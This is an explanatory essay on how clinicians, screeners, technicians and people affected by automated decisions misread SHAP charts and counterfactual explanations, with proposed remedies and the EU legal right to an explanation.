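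People who saw Shapley values were best at identifying which facts had counted for or against them, which is what Shapley values are meant to show. They also felt more able to change the result than people who saw no explanation, but they were hardly any better at saying how to change it.

One of the two right answers about how to change the result was to ask for a larger loan. Few people would guess that, which probably explains why those without an explanation scored below the 1.0 expected from tossing a coin. People with the points table could look up the answer. The counterfactuals covered only the amount and length of the loan, and people who saw them did worse than those with no explanation when asked how changing other facts would affect the result.

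Xuan and colleagues cite a study of a university admissions algorithm in which explanations that showed how the algorithm worked improved people's tested understanding of it, although they did not feel that they understood it better.

Even people trained in data science can find SHAP charts hard to read. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use such tools. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), participants were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations and found them more mentally demanding.

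### Common misreadings

Readers may mistake an input's contribution to a prediction for a cause of the outcome. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, trained models to identify which of 233 patients were free of diabetes after weight-loss surgery. SHAP ranked weight regain among the most influential inputs, and the paper treats it as a modifiable "determinant" of remission. But the hospital had recorded weight and remission at the same time. Regaining weight may have brought the diabetes back, or diabetes drugs may have made patients gain weight, and weight regain would have a large attribution in either case. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes, but a doctor who remembers only the title will miss this caveat.

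Another mistake is to assume that changing an input that contributes to a prediction will change the outcome itself. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin and a lower predicted risk might lead someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The transfusion might well lower the predicted risk, because haemoglobin is one of the model's inputs, but that doesn't mean it would help the patient's heart.

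Some people also read an explanation as evidence that the prediction is right. Nine of the 15 heart specialists thought the SHAP chart gave them useful information about accuracy. SHAP contributions add up to the prediction whether or not it is correct, and a model can rank the right factor first and still give it too much weight. The chart can help people judge accuracy indirectly, for example by drawing attention to an impossible blood value.

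A plot's scale can make a prediction look stronger than it is. Participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) said the changing scale of SHAP plots had misled them, because the software drew long bars even when every contribution was small. On the maintenance desk, the plot for a train with a 2% risk could look as alarming as the plot for one with a 40% risk.

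Finally, readers may think an explanation lists every reason for a prediction. In one chart, Xuan and colleagues showed how the prediction changed with two measurements they had picked at random from those the model used. Only about a quarter of participants recognised that the chart could not show whether these two mattered most.

A short list of the top inputs can leave out most of what affected a prediction. Suppose a model with 40 inputs estimates a train's risk at 26 percentage points above average. The top five inputs add 12 points, and the other 35 add 0.4 points each, or 14 in total. A technician who sees only the top five will miss more than half of the increase. A sixth line, "35 other inputs: +14", would prevent this.

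### Names that suit the model

Operators' knowledge of their work doesn't help them if they can't tell what an input is. *The Need for Interpretable Features*, a later paper by Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), draws on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. In all five, confusion about the inputs was a major obstacle to using the model. In child welfare, the inputs caused more confusion and distrust than the model or the type of explanation did.

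The problem arises because developers change data to suit the algorithm. They may replace a category with several true-or-false inputs, express a reading as its distance from the average, or fill in a missing value. Each step can improve the model's predictions, but an explanation built from the results describes quantities that nobody uses at work. On the maintenance desk, the changes might look like this:

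| What the model receives | What a technician could use |
|---|---|
| Standardised motor current: 2.0 | Door-motor current: 12 amps (usual range 6 to 10) |
| Age 4 to 8 years: FALSE; age over 8 years: TRUE | Door mechanism: over eight years old |
| Mean pressure, 24 hours | Tank pressure over the last 24 hours, shown as a curve |
| Oil temperature: 61°C | Oil temperature: no reading, fleet average of 61°C used |

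Without the label in the last row, a technician might look for the cause of a temperature that nobody measured. Satellite operators who worked with Zytek and colleagues asked for this kind of label because they had confused filled-in values with real ones. Security analysts preferred the original network logs to the model's summaries of them because they had to investigate specific internet addresses.

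A clearly worded explanation won't convince an expert if the input it cites makes no sense to them. The Colorado tool showed that two missing parental birth dates lowered a child's risk score. A screener understood this but wrote that they couldn't "imagine" it was protective. Perhaps agencies keep fuller records on families they have dealt with often, and the model had learned to associate missing data with lower risk. A newcomer might have accepted the reason without question, but an experienced screener had grounds to doubt the score.

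### Do the remedies work?

Zytek and colleagues responded to the screeners' comments by cutting their tool's default list from more than 400 inputs to ten, replacing "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings", and combining overlapping age inputs by adding their contributions. These changes are sensible, but nobody tested whether screeners misread the new version less often.

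The tool's labels could cause misreadings. It uses the screeners' own terms, calling inputs that raise the score "risk factors" and inputs that lower it "protective factors". In child welfare, a protective factor is something that helps keep a child safe, so the label suggests a cause. That may be why the missing birth dates seemed so absurd. The label "lowers the score" would be less familiar to screeners but more accurate.

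Several heart specialists asked for reference ranges, which would show whether a blood value was normal. A reference range would also have helped with the Mayo Clinic example of a respiratory rate of 16, which the researchers called elevated although it was below the median for patients sent home. But a normal reading can still raise a prediction, for instance when most similar patients have a lower value. A reader who sees "normal" beside "raises the risk" may think one of them is a mistake. Xuan and colleagues cite a study in which adding context to an explanation made people feel they understood it better, but this finding does not show that they misread it less.

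The evidence on training is mixed. A short explanation made the SHAP chart's labels clear to the heart specialists. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes another study in which people without machine-learning training found SHAP hard to understand at first but informative afterwards. However, most people in Xuan and colleagues' study missed the limits of the explanations, even with a short description of each one on the same page as the questions. Training would probably work better if operators practised on questions they can't answer from a chart. For example, a trainer could show a technician a list with high motor current at the top, ask whether a new motor would prevent the failure, and then explain why the list doesn't show this.

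A warning on the screen is a simpler option. *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for non-experts, suggests telling users that changing an important input may not change the real outcome. This addresses the most dangerous misreading, but operators who see the same warning on every alert will soon stop reading it.

Eight of the 15 heart specialists wanted more than one type of explanation, and some suggested showing the SHAP chart first and the counterfactuals only on request. This saves time for people who don't need the detail, but it helps less for people who have misunderstood the SHAP chart, because they have no reason to ask for the counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that these people are often the most confident.

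Language models can also turn a chart into sentences. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared a prediction alone, a prediction with a SHAP or LIME chart, and a chart with a ChatGPT summary. Participants said they understood best when they had both the chart and the summary. But in the French study, how well people felt they understood diverged from their test results, and such ratings can't show whether the summaries contained errors.

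A summary of the chart can easily introduce errors. Suppose the attributions for a train are +0.13 for door-motor current and −0.02 for temperature. A language model might write, "The door motor is failing because it is drawing unusually high current, although it is still running cool." This adds a diagnosis and a cause, and the attributions don't show whether the current is high or the temperature is low. The sentence sounds like something a colleague would say after inspecting the train, so a technician may be less likely to question it than a bar chart.

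Software can check that the numbers and directions in a summary match the attributions, but it has more trouble detecting an unjustified use of "because". A fixed template is duller but much safer, since a sentence such as "High current raised the predicted risk by 13 points compared with the average train" is true whenever the attribution is correct and the reading is above its reference range.

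### People affected by a decision

The same difficulties apply to patients, borrowers and benefit claimants, who usually see an explanation only once and have nobody to train them. In one case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law entitles people in this position to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the agency actually used their data to reach the result (C-203/22). A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

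The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, and the French experiment gives the idea some support. People who saw counterfactuals were about twice as good as people with no explanation at saying how to change the result, but worse at judging how other facts would affect it. An explanation could therefore satisfy the court and still leave someone unable to see that the model had used another fact about them unfairly.

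Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to get an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A SHAP chart can't do this alone, because it doesn't show whether the caseworker followed the score, overruled it or never looked at it.

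In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered whether SHAP charts would meet the requirements of EU data protection law. One called them "too difficult for me", and others thought they might mislead. But one expert pointed out that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because it would show them where to inquire further. For example, a borrower who finds an old address in the chart can ask the bank to correct it without understanding Shapley values.

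### What a correct reading leaves out

The Mayo Clinic model gave a 79-year-old patient an 85% probability of admission. A nurse who avoids all these mistakes and correctly reads a faithful SHAP chart of that prediction would know that low oxygen, age and shortness of breath raised it above the average. She still wouldn't know how often the model is wrong about patients like this one.

The chart shows neither the model's general error rate nor its tendency to overestimate, though both are informative. Brown and colleagues report that the model's precision was 63%, so more than a third of the patients it flagged went home. Their correction for its overestimates would reduce this patient's 85% to about 77%, and a prediction of 50%, the threshold for an alert, to about 32%.

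To find the missing figure, the hospital could look up earlier patients over 75 who arrived short of breath and had a similar prediction, then show the nurse how many it admitted. If there were only 20 such patients and it admitted 15, the 95% interval for the admission rate would run from about 53% to 89%, so the display should give the number of patients as well as the percentage.
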